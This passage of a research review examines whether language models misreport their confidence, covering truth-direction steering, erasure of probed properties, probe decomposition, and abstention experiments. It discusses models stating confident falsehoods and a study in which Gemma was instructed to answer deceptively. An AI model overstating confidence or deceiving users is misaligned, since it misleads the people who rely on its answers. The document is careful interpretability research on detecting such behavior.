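The choice of heads looks less secure. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected heads with a more flexible method that compresses each head's activations into a short code. Its top 48 heads in Qwen2.5 7B overlapped very little with the 48 that linear probes selected. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, its selection improved on the original method by an average of 20% in relative terms. The paper also reports that steering the heads chosen by linear probes often made the output unstable and sometimes increased hallucination.

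The most informative replication is Wang and Veitch's *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They steered Alpaca at the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and at 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the original kind of steering vector, steering the heads with the most accurate probes worked clearly better, which seems to show that the model encodes truthfulness in those heads.

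Wang and Veitch then replaced the vectors with edits optimized to raise the probability of truthful reference answers relative to untruthful ones. At the selected heads, these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but they often worked equally well at the random heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was just as effective, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. Successful steering at a location is therefore weak evidence that the model stores anything about truth there.

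### The argument for misreporting

Li and colleagues don't claim that LLaMA misreports its uncertainty, and they say they have no mechanistic account of what the intervention does. But their results suggest the following argument:

1. A probe can tell true answers from false ones by reading the model's activations.
2. Adding the same vectors on every question makes the model state truths that it did not state before.
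3. The vectors don't contain those truths, so the model must supply them.
4. If the model can supply a truth when steered, that truth was already available when it gave a false answer without steering.
5. Stating a falsehood flatly when the truth is available expresses more confidence than the available information warrants, so the false answer was a misreport.

#### What the probes and vectors pick up

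The probes may have learned something other than truth, though their accuracy is undisputed. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of TruthfulQA answers, such as word count and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

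Any vector from the average false answer to the average true one is likely to include this difference in style. It may also reflect caution, or a preference for dry statements over popular sayings, since the false answers are mostly things people like to repeat. The random direction in the original experiment doesn't control for this, because a random vector doesn't correspond to any consistent style. A better control would be a vector from plain answers to hedged or negated ones with the same truth value.

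Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA can depend heavily on these cues. Namjoo and colleagues built a test set in which the false answers contained hedges and negations, while the true ones were bare assertions. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 27% on it, far worse than guessing. After training on a subset of TruthfulQA chosen to weaken the cues, the same kind of classifier scored 45%. Computing the steering vectors from that subset would be a simple way to test how much of their effect remains when the cues are weaker.

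Style is unlikely to account for everything the probes detect. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, well above the surface classifier, although the two used different sets of answers. Li and colleagues also had people mark LLaMA's answers without knowing whether the model had been steered, and report that the intervention did not drastically change the style.

A related criticism of the benchmark is that simple rules can exploit it by comparing the answer options, for example by finding the odd one out. This matters less here because LLaMA scored each answer separately and so couldn't use such rules. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that they could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a two-option version to prevent this.

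A more serious difficulty is that these probes, like the truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt, read activations at the end of a complete answer. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show what information LLaMA's activations carried while the model was generating an answer.

#### More truth or more caution

A higher truthfulness score can mean that the model states more truths or that it says less. Suppose a model is choosing between three replies to a question about walking under a ladder: the misconception (bad luck), the truth (nothing happens) and "no comment". For simplicity, treat each reply as a single token. The model converts the logits *z* into probabilities with the formula

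pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and always gives the most probable reply. The table compares two vectors it might receive.

| Reply | No steering | Vector toward the truth | Vector toward caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 2.0 (56%) | 1.5 (35%) | 2.0 (38%) |
| Truth | 1.4 (31%) | 1.9 (52%) | 1.4 (21%) |
| "No comment" | 0.5 (13%) | 0.5 (13%) | 2.1 (42%) |

A vector that lowers the false answer's logit by 0.5 and raises the true answer's by 0.5 increases the probability of the true answer from 31% to 52%, and the model now gives it. A vector that instead raises the logit of "no comment" by 1.6 makes that the top reply. Both vectors replace a false answer with one that scores as truthful, but the second makes the true answer less probable than it was before the intervention.

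Measuring informativeness would distinguish the two cases, as would a multiple-choice test that offered only the misconception and the truth. Before steering, the model favors the misconception by about 1.8 to 1. The cautious vector leaves this ratio unchanged, while the vector toward the truth shifts it to about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the truth.

The published informativeness scores support the claim that LLaMA and its relatives stated more truths when steered. For Alpaca, 66.6% of steered answers were true and only about 2% were uninformative. Even if every uninformative answer was true, at least 64% of answers were both true and informative, compared with at most 32.7% before steering. Answers like "No comment" can therefore explain very little of Alpaca's improvement. By the same calculation, true, informative answers account for at least half of Vicuna's improvement. For LLaMA, Li and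 colleagues print the answers from a run in which truthfulness rose from 31.6% to 54.5% and 6.7% of the steered answers were uninformative. True, informative answers must account for at least 70% of that rise.

The multiple-choice results are less favorable. Alpaca's truthfulness rose by 34 points when it wrote its own answers, but it ranked a true reference answer first on only 4% more of the questions. LLaMA's multiple-choice score rose by 0.2 points in the experiment with 5% of the questions. If the vectors mainly made truths more probable than misconceptions, these scores would probably have risen more. But Wang and Veitch point out that a model answering in its own words may be unlikely to produce any of the reference answers, so how it ranks them can be a poor guide to what it generates.

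Other versions of the intervention show how caution can raise the truthfulness score. When Li and colleagues selected individual coordinates instead of whole heads, 55.3% of LLaMA's answers were true, ten points more than with whole heads, but informativeness was only about 71%. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found that stronger steering of Llama 2 7B Chat raised truthfulness and multiple-choice scores but lowered informativeness, and attributes both changes to the model encoding more truthfulness. The rise in multiple-choice scores fits that explanation, but greater caution would explain the fall in informativeness just as well.

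The prompt may also have encouraged caution, since it included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain, along with an example of that reply. Part of the vectors' effect may have been to make LLaMA follow this instruction more often.

#### Where the new content comes from

The argument's best support is that a fixed set of vectors is too small and too general to contain the answers. Together, the 48 heads receive the same 6,144 numbers for every question, and in the two-fold tests Li and colleagues computed those numbers from questions other than the ones being tested. Asked which cities get more snow than Montreal, LLaMA said without steering that Montreal gets more than any other city in Canada. With steering, it named Buffalo, Syracuse and Burlington, which the vectors can't have supplied.

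The reasoning is weaker when the true answer is a denial. When asked about walking under a ladder, the model predicted bad luck without steering and answered "Nothing happens if you walk under a ladder" with steering. Steering could produce this answer by pushing the model toward denial in general, even if the model had no stored fact about ladders. Steering changed eight of the 22 answers about superstitions from false to true, and most of the new answers deny or play down an effect.

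TruthfulQA also contains questions whose answer is a particular name but whose wording suggests a more famous one. One describes a chess-playing software entrepreneur called Elon and asks for his last name, which is Gasper. In the three categories of such questions, steering changed 13 of 46 answers from false to true according to the automatic marking, but none of the 13 gave the right name. For the Gasper question, the model replaced "Elon Musk." with a short biography of Elon Musk. Asked to complete the name of the actress Jennifer Love Hewitt, it wrote only "Jennifer". Some of the other new answers were "I have no comment" or "The answer is not known."

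LLaMA may never have learned about Elon Gasper, in which case steering had no knowledge to bring out. These examples show that an answer can change from false to true on this test without the model recovering the fact, though they don't show that it lacked the truth in other cases. The marking also makes clear mistakes, such as accepting a steered answer that Salieri and Mozart were not contemporaries.

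#### From steered runs to ordinary ones

A truth that steering brings out may not have been available on the ordinary run. In the example above, the truth was already fairly likely before steering, with a logit of 1.4 and a probability of 31%. Suppose it had instead started at −3.0, with a probability of about 0.5%. A stronger vector that raised its logit by 4.9 and lowered the misconception's by 0.5 would produce the same final probabilities, with the truth at 52%. The steered result alone therefore can't show whether the truth was close to being chosen on the ordinary run.

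The strength of the intervention makes this a practical concern. If the outputs for true and false answers formed two bell curves of equal spread, an accuracy of 83% would put their averages about two standard deviations apart. Li and colleagues shift each chosen head's output by fifteen standard deviations, at least seven times the typical difference between a true answer and a false one. A shift that large could activate a connection that is never active on an ordinary run, like the extra one imagined for network A.

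One reasonable reply is that a shift that is extreme for one head may be modest for the model as a whole, because each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Random vectors at twenty standard deviations have only a weak effect, which supports this reply but doesn't show that a large shift along θ works through the same connections as ordinary activity.

A further problem is that an intervention can change what a model says without amplifying a signal already at the edited location. Wang and Veitch optimized their edits using truthful and untruthful answers, and the edits worked even at heads where probes found little. Li and colleagues computed their vectors by a simpler method, so the comparison isn't exact, but both experiments rely on labels that were not available to LLaMA.

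Prompting supports much the same conclusion without intervening directly on the activations. When Li and colleagues put examples from 5% of the questions into LLaMA's prompt, 49.5% of its answers were true and almost all were informative, a better combined score than steering achieved with the same share of the questions. The model could therefore produce many more true answers under other conditions but, as with the polar bear and the arctic fox in the experiments of Simhi and colleagues, this doesn't establish whether those answers were available to it when it answered wrongly.

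Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that ablating the truth vector consistently lowered TruthfulQA scores. This suggests that the models relied on something along that direction when they answered truthfully, although that something could have been a habit of denial or caution. The result doesn't show that the same information was available on the questions they had answered falsely. Researchers would have to test those questions specifically, for example by measuring how much probability the models gave the true answers before any intervention.

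#### Misconceptions and doubt

Even if the truth was available, whether the false answer was a misreport depends on what the model's probabilities mean. If LLaMA gives "nothing happens" a probability of 31% on the ladder question, this could reflect doubt about the superstition, or an estimate that about a third of texts containing such a question go on to reject the superstition. LLaMA was originally trained to predict text, and TruthfulQA consists of questions on which common text differs from the truth. A model can represent both answers without being uncertain about what happens when someone walks under a ladder.

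The original TruthfulQA results are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA but did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same form, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for many of the errors. They also thought it would be hard, with the interpretability methods of the time, to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer it doesn't give.

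The prompt makes the claim of misreporting more plausible. Its instructions were to answer literally about the real world, beware of common myths, and give a definite answer only when completely certain. Under those instructions, a flat statement that you will have bad luck expresses certainty, and much more clearly than Mistral's bare "1972" did. If the model's actual confidence was 56%, "I have no comment" would have been the accurate reply.

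The cautious answers are poor evidence that the model knew the truth, but they could be good evidence that it had overstated its confidence, if steering produced them selectively. A vector that made "no comment" more likely everywhere would replace right answers as readily as wrong ones, whereas one that gave the model's own uncertainty more influence would mostly replace answers that were already doubtful. Truthfulness scores can't distinguish these cases, because "no comment" counts as truthful whichever answer it replaces.

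These results also don't transfer easily to Yokozuna. There is no common misconception about his birth year, and if Mistral never stored the correct year, 1966, it could have misreported only its uncertainty when it answered "1972" without qualification.

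## Experiments that remove or add correctness directions

Steering shows what a model can do when someone changes its activations. To find out what it relies on otherwise, researchers take information away.

### Erasing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure. They train a linear probe to read a property, then remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction. For an activation *h* and a direction *w*, the erased version is

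h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The probe now gives every input the same score. The researchers repeat the removal with new probes until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how much worse it does.

They tested this on BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. The table covers six properties that they erased from BERT's last layer. The word to be predicted was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

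| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | BERT's accuracy after (%) | After random erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
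| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. But erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, while erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered it by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy (about 0.09), though six properties are too few to establish much.

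The last column shows what happened when the researchers removed the same number of random directions. BERT's activations contain only 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions leaves little information and would have caused most of the damage in the first row. When the researchers made the task harder by hiding the word from BERT, accuracy was 4.7% whether they erased grammatical roles or random directions, so that version provides no evidence that BERT used grammatical roles.

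Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers. When the word was hidden, erasing broad parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only toward the last layers. When the word was visible, later layers largely rebuilt what the researchers had erased from any of the first seven layers, and probes on those later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If a researcher erased Mistral's correctness direction at one layer and the model still answered "1972", it might have recomputed the signal in a later layer.

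### Complete and selective erasure

An erasure should be complete, removing all of the signal, and selective, leaving everything else intact. Otherwise, the result can be misleading. For example, if erasing the model's doubt about Yokozuna's birth year also erases its knowledge of who he is, the answer may change because of the lost knowledge rather than the lost doubt.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the erasure. After a complete erasure, a validation probe should give equal probability to all *k* values of the property. For the probabilities P that it actually gives, and equal probabilities U,

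completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(P, U)

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. To measure selectivity, they use a probe for some other property and compare its output before and after:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where *m* is the largest difference possible. They call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability.

For example, suppose that after an erasure a probe still gives "the answer will be right" a probability of 0.7. This differs from 0.5 by 0.2, so completeness is 0.6. Suppose also that the probability from a probe for whether the question is about a famous person drops from 0.9 to 0.75. The drop is 0.15 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.83. Reliability is about 0.70.

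Canby and colleagues tested six methods for changing whether BERT represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", a method should ideally change the represented number of the subject, "boy", without affecting the representation of the nearby noun, "keys". All six methods had a tradeoff between changing the first completely and leaving the second alone, and none was reliable in every layer. Methods that erase a property were much less reliable than methods that switch it to its other value, for example from singular to plural. The more reliable interventions also changed BERT's output more.

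These results are a reason to give less weight to an erasure that has no effect. They also come from a property that is easy to define, while correctness is harder because it correlates with how famous the subject is and how much the model recalls about it. If a model's doubt consists of weak recall, as Cheang and colleagues' work suggests for many errors, it isn't clear what it would mean to erase the doubt and leave recall intact.

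### Components shared by answers and confidence

Researchers can also damage parts of the model and compare the effects on the answer and on the probe's output. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a P(IK) probe to predict, from the last layer's output at the end of a question, what share of 32 sampled answers would be right.

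In the first experiment, they blanked out the subject of a factual question, such as "Google Street View" in a question about who owns it. They then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far this brought back both the probability of the right answer (*m*) and the probe's output (*p*). If the same parts of the model are responsible for both, the two should recover in proportion:

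(m_restored − m_blanked) / (m_original − m_blanked) = (p_restored − p_blanked) / (p_original − p_blanked)

Suppose blanking lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.1, and the probe's output from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one activation brings the probe's output halfway back, to 0.6, the probability of the right answer should also rise halfway, to 0.45. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation between locations.

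Teplica and colleagues then replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward step in the models with zeros. The change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. But it typically explained only a third of the variation in that loss, and removing a whole step can damage a model's ability to write coherent text. The researchers also removed random sets of components and estimated the effect of each component by regression. The effects on the probe and on accuracy again correlated better than chance in all but one case.

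They conclude that the models produce answers and uncertainty largely in the same places, and that the probe therefore picks up uncertainty from the process of answering and not from a separate assessment. The evidence supports this for factual recall, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty affects the answer. Disrupting a shared mechanism could change both, even if removing the uncertainty alone would leave the answer unchanged.

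The activations their probe reads also have limited influence on the answer, because they come from the last layer at the end of the question. They could directly affect only the first token of the answer, and could affect later tokens only through the choice of that first token. The same information in an earlier layer could have more influence.

The patching results also leave out the errors that matter most here, because Teplica and colleagues dropped any question for which the model gave the right answer's first token a probability of 5% or less. The models were confidently wrong on one such question, which asked what instrument Terence Blanchard plays. In some of these cases the probe was confidently wrong too, and the researchers suggest it may have been following the process that led the model to its wrong answer. If so, the probe was measuring how strongly the model recalled an answer,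 right or wrong, and the model seems to have had no internal signal that its answer was wrong.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction may combine several kinds of information, only some of which affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of features from a long list, with only a few active at a time:

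h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each feature *i* has a fixed direction dᵢ, and fᵢ is how active it is on a given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could recognize, such as a topic, but nothing guarantees this. The same sum splits up the score of a probe with direction *w*:

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

A feature can therefore line up closely with the probe and still contribute nothing, if it is rarely active.

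Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how much small changes in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had little in common. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

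They then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features from near the top of both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still replied with "True" or "False" every time, so it hadn't simply broken down. When the researchers chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12% of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

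The shared features have an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. But a further comparison of removals shows that sensitivity alone was a poor guide.

| Removed from the activations | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The probe's entire direction | 18 |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 18 |
| 16 features near the top of both lists | 12 |
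| 16 features that line up best with the probe | 6 |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5 |
| 16 random features | 1 |

The second row takes into account how active each feature is, and removing those features flipped as many answers as removing the whole direction. So despite the paper's title, the model did use part of what this probe reads. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction aren't necessarily the ones that affect the answers. Removing the entire direction at layer 20 didn't flip the other 82% of answers, either because they didn't depend on it or because later layers compensated.

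When a model was instructed to answer incorrectly, removing 16 shared features made it follow that instruction more often rather than answer more honestly. In a test on 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Those figures imply that 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supply evidence for "True", so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False". The counts give this some support. At most 45% of the model's original "True" answers were correct, but at least 81% of those that flipped to "False" had been correct, so the removal mainly affected true statements. However, the instruction itself pushed the model toward "False" on true statements, which may have made its "True" answers on those statements the easiest to flip.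 In that case, removing any general preference for the word "True" would have flipped the same answers.

This is a single preprint, and most of its evidence comes from one layer of one model instructed to deceive. The probe also measures whether a supplied statement is true. The results therefore don't show what a model does with a signal that its own honest answer may be wrong.

### Steering toward correct reasoning

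Inference-time intervention added directions that helped a model state facts it may have stored, whereas a reasoning task requires the model to work out the answer. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, studied such a task with a transformer of 3 million parameters, small enough that they could test many directions with little compute. They trained it from scratch on a number puzzle in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step, including "BACK" when it abandons a path and returns to an earlier state.

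In one puzzle, the model has to make 425 from the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can no longer reach the target without undoing that step. If it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, it can subtract 75 and finish. The researchers could therefore label every intermediate state by whether the target was still reachable, and each attempt by whether its final answer was right.

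The model solved 71% of the puzzles. Early in an attempt, probes predicted well above chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. By then the model has written out most or all of its calculations, so the activations that give the highest AUROC come too late to improve the search.

Nwadike and colleagues tested three candidates for a useful direction: the weights of a probe, the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect attempts, and a vector optimized directly to make right answers more probable. They added each one at different layers, positions and strengths, and compared the results with unsteered attempts at the same puzzles.

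No steering method reliably improved the answers. In the tests on attention heads, the difference between averages and the optimized vector did best, each improving 5 of 256 answers, but the first worsened 4 others and the second worsened 3. Adding the probe's direction at all 22 heads improved 3 answers and worsened 7. Steering at more points in an attempt changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

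The search may have missed a better setting, because the researchers compared steering strengths on only 16 validation puzzles at a time, too few to detect an improvement of a few percent. But the optimized vector is a fairly demanding test of whether adding any fixed vector would work, since it was trained directly to produce right answers and still didn't do so consistently.

This failure is less clear evidence about whether the model used its information about correctness, because a signal that a path is failing need not contain the right path. After 6 × 75 = 450, such a signal could lead the model to go back, but it wouldn't indicate that the model should multiply 10 by 50. Pushing the activations toward "correct" could even do harm, because the model might then treat a hopeless state as promising and not go back.

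If that were the whole explanation, we might expect pushing the model's activations toward "incorrect" to help. Nwadike and colleagues tried this by reversing the difference between averages and found no consistent benefit. But a constant push in that direction could also make the model abandon good paths. A better test would be to apply the push only on failing paths and count how often the model then goes back.

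Steering did change how often the model wrote "BACK" and how long its attempts were, but its reasoning did not consistently improve. The experiments are good evidence that a direction can predict success without being useful for producing it. They don't show whether the model relies on the same information to decide when to turn back. Testing that would require erasing the direction instead of adding to it.

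### A right value in the last layer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a probe found the answer, whereas in the puzzle a probe could detect failure without finding it. The paper studies what it calls procedural hallucinations, where a model gives the wrong answer although its prompt determines the right one. A typical prompt assigns "apple" to one label and "banana" to another, adds hundreds of tokens of filler, and asks for the value of the first label. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times to make the task harder.

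Karim and colleagues distinguish replies that name the wrong one of about 50 candidate words from replies that name none of them. For wrong candidates, they trained a linear probe to read the right word from the activation that produces the answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, with 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, the probe recovered the right word in 74% of these errors, compared with about 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens, it recovered the right word in 39%. In a task that asked for the first of several values given to the same label, the figures were 35% and 12%.

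They describe this as a gap between available and used information, and define the efficiency of the model as

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the right word, H is the last layer's activation, Y is the candidate the model favors, and I is the information that one carries about the other. Here "available" means only that the activation carries the information, not that it does so in a form that can change the answer. The numerator also measures how well the model's choice matches the right word, so a low η shows that the choice fails to reflect the information, without showing why.

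At 256 tokens, the probe recovered 74% from the last layer but only 8% from the middle layer. After the last layer, the model only converts the output into token probabilities, so the right word may have been present in a form that has little effect on this conversion. Alternatively, the right word may have been a close runner-up, which a probe could learn to promote by discounting the repeated word. That explanation is less plausible at 512 tokens, because in a similar run at that length the right word's logit averaged about 7 below its strongest rival's, which makes it more than a thousand times less probable.

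To find out why the model didn't give the right word, Karim and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts with the same labels and values. One prompt in each pair had random filler, and the other had the repeated wrong word. Copying the output of certain late attention layers from the random-filler run into the repeated-word run restored up to 36% of the right word's advantage over the wrong one in Gemma 2 2B. Copying the output of late feed-forward steps often reduced that advantage, by 20% in the last layer of Qwen. They conclude that late attention retrieves the right value and late feed-forward steps then corrupt it.

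The patching supports the role of attention but fits poorly with the claim about feed-forward steps. The copied outputs came from the easier prompt, so if the feed-forward steps in the harder run had been causing the error, replacing their outputs should have helped the right word, but it did harm. In these runs, the original feed-forward steps may even have been partly compensating for the repeated word.

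Restating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. Karim and colleagues also designed controls that restate something irrelevant or the wrong value, but they report results only for restating the right value. Because each restatement supplies the value again, the improvement shows that Qwen can give the value when a copy is nearby, but not that the original copy was still usable 1,024 tokens later.

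## Experiments on declining to answer and backtracking

Mistral could not have worked out Yokozuna's birth year from its uncertainty alone, but it could have used that uncertainty to avoid committing to 1972. Tests of whether a model uses its uncertainty should therefore also cover whether it answers at all and, for models that reason in writing, whether it settles on an answer or goes back to check.

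### Offering a way out

The most detailed study of declining to answer is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the wrong options range from a plausible name to "Golden Gate". The experiment has four phases.

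In Phase 1, each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, after calibrating it by temperature scaling. This divides the logits *z* by a constant τ before converting them into probabilities:

p = softmax(z / τ)

τ was chosen on a separate set of 1,000 questions to minimize calibration error. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which means the raw probabilities were far too extreme. The models could not decline to answer in Phase 1, so that option could not have influenced this measure.

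Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% in Phase 1.

That is a modest gain for declining more than half of the questions. The number of right answers fell by 53% (from 637 to 300) and the number of wrong ones by 63% (from 363 to 134), so GPT-4o gave up right answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones. Its Phase 1 confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.75, was a better guide to which questions to decline. If the scores for right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal spread, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 82%.

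The researchers modeled the decision with a logistic regression:

Pr(decline) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and difficulty is GPT-4o's average accuracy on the question over 20 runs with the options in different orders. A rise of 0.1 in Phase 1 confidence lowered the probability of declining by about 12 percentage points. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. The exact figure is uncertain, because their coefficients for a regression on confidence alone give a threshold of 56%.

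Confidence was the best single predictor of declining, though it left most of the variation unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a rough equivalent of the share of variation explained, was 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for a numerical summary of the question's wording and 0.005 for how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question. These comparisons make it less likely that GPT-4o declined only because questions were hard or obscure. But the last two controls were weak, because the summary kept only 23% of the variation in the original representation of the wording and the Wikipedia search failed for almost a third of the questions.

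#### A cautious prompt and an excluded model

The Phase 2 prompt encouraged the models to decline. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." A model might have declined because it treated a question as having no correct option, or because it was following an instruction to be careful. The results show that models can connect confidence to declining when prompted to. They are weaker evidence about how models handle ordinary questions, which have no fifth option. Running Phase 2 with the fifth option but without the warning would show how much the warning contributed.

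Even with this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, which left little to model, and the researchers excluded it from their analysis. The exclusion matters for explaining confident falsehoods, because Llama might have been too confident to decline, or its confidence might have had little effect on the decision. The conclusion that confidence predicts declining in every model therefore applies only to the four they analyzed (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B), which declined between 27% and 82% of the questions.

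### Steering the decision to decline

In Phase 3, the researchers tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma 3 27B, the model whose activations they could change. They built the steering vector from Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question, they calculated a margin between the best of the four answers and the option to decline:

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

where C is the calibrated probability of each option. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over 25 questions with a high margin, did the same for 25 with a low margin, and took the difference. Then they added or subtracted this vector while Gemma answered 500 other questions. The push was at most 6% of the size of the activation, far gentler than the one Li and colleagues used in inference-time intervention.

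Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30 to 40.

The vector changed how often Gemma declined much more than which questions it declined. With the strongest push toward low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. These figures imply that about 51% of the additional answers were right, so the push toward low confidence removed right and wrong answers in nearly equal numbers. A general preference for option 5 would produce much the same result. A real drop in confidence might too, because Gemma's confidence was already a poor predictor of its accuracy (AUROC 0.63).

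#### What the design builds in

The steering vector came from a contrast between high-margin and low-margin groups that already included the option to decline. Average confidence was 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group, and the average probability of declining was 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. The vector may therefore combine confidence in an answer with a tendency to choose option 5, the option to decline. If so, that tendency alone could account for some, perhaps most, of the effect.

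The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an intervention among the routes by which it might work. One route was a shift of confidence from the option to decline toward the real answers, and they measured it as

M₁ = (change in the best real option's probability) − (change in C₅)

The other was a change in policy, which made Gemma more or less likely to decline at the same confidence in its best answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to the shift in confidence and 26% to the change in policy.

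But M₁ is the change in the margin *m*, and the margin determined whether Gemma answered or declined. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it declined exactly when C₅ was higher than the probability of every real answer. Any intervention that made Gemma switch from answering to declining therefore had to lower the margin, whether or not it affected anything that should be called confidence.

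Suppose that, on one question, Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 0.37, the other three answers 0.38 in total, and option 5, which declines to answer, 0.25. (The 0.37 and 0.25 are Gemma's averages without steering.) An intervention then doubles only the weight of option 5. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best answer has 0.30, the other three have 0.30 in total, and option 5 has 0.40. Gemma declines, and M₁ is about −0.22, which counts as a shift of confidence under the analysis. But the best answer still has 49% of the probability that goes to real answers, so Gemma has become more inclined to decline without becoming less sure of that answer relative to the other three.

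The researchers derived the steering vector from Phase 2 because they argue that a vector should come from the setting in which it will be applied, and only Phase 2 included a choice to decline. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the vector would reflect confidence rather than accuracy. They also balanced the option numbers so that the vector would not just favor "2" over "3". In the mediation analysis, they compared each steered question with the same question before steering. The share attributed to confidence stayed at about 71% when they added a measure of difficulty.

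These controls address differences between questions, but not the overlap between the mediator and the outcome. The probability of the best answer fell whenever that of option 5 rose, but this adds little evidence because probabilities have to sum to one. A more convincing test would build the vector from Phase 1, when there was no option 5, and check whether it still changed how often Gemma declined in Phase 2. A comparison with random vectors of the same size would also help, as it did in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

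### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, the researchers changed the rule for declining to answer and left the activations alone. They prompted the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above a threshold *T*, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask an all-knowing adviser. They varied *T* from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

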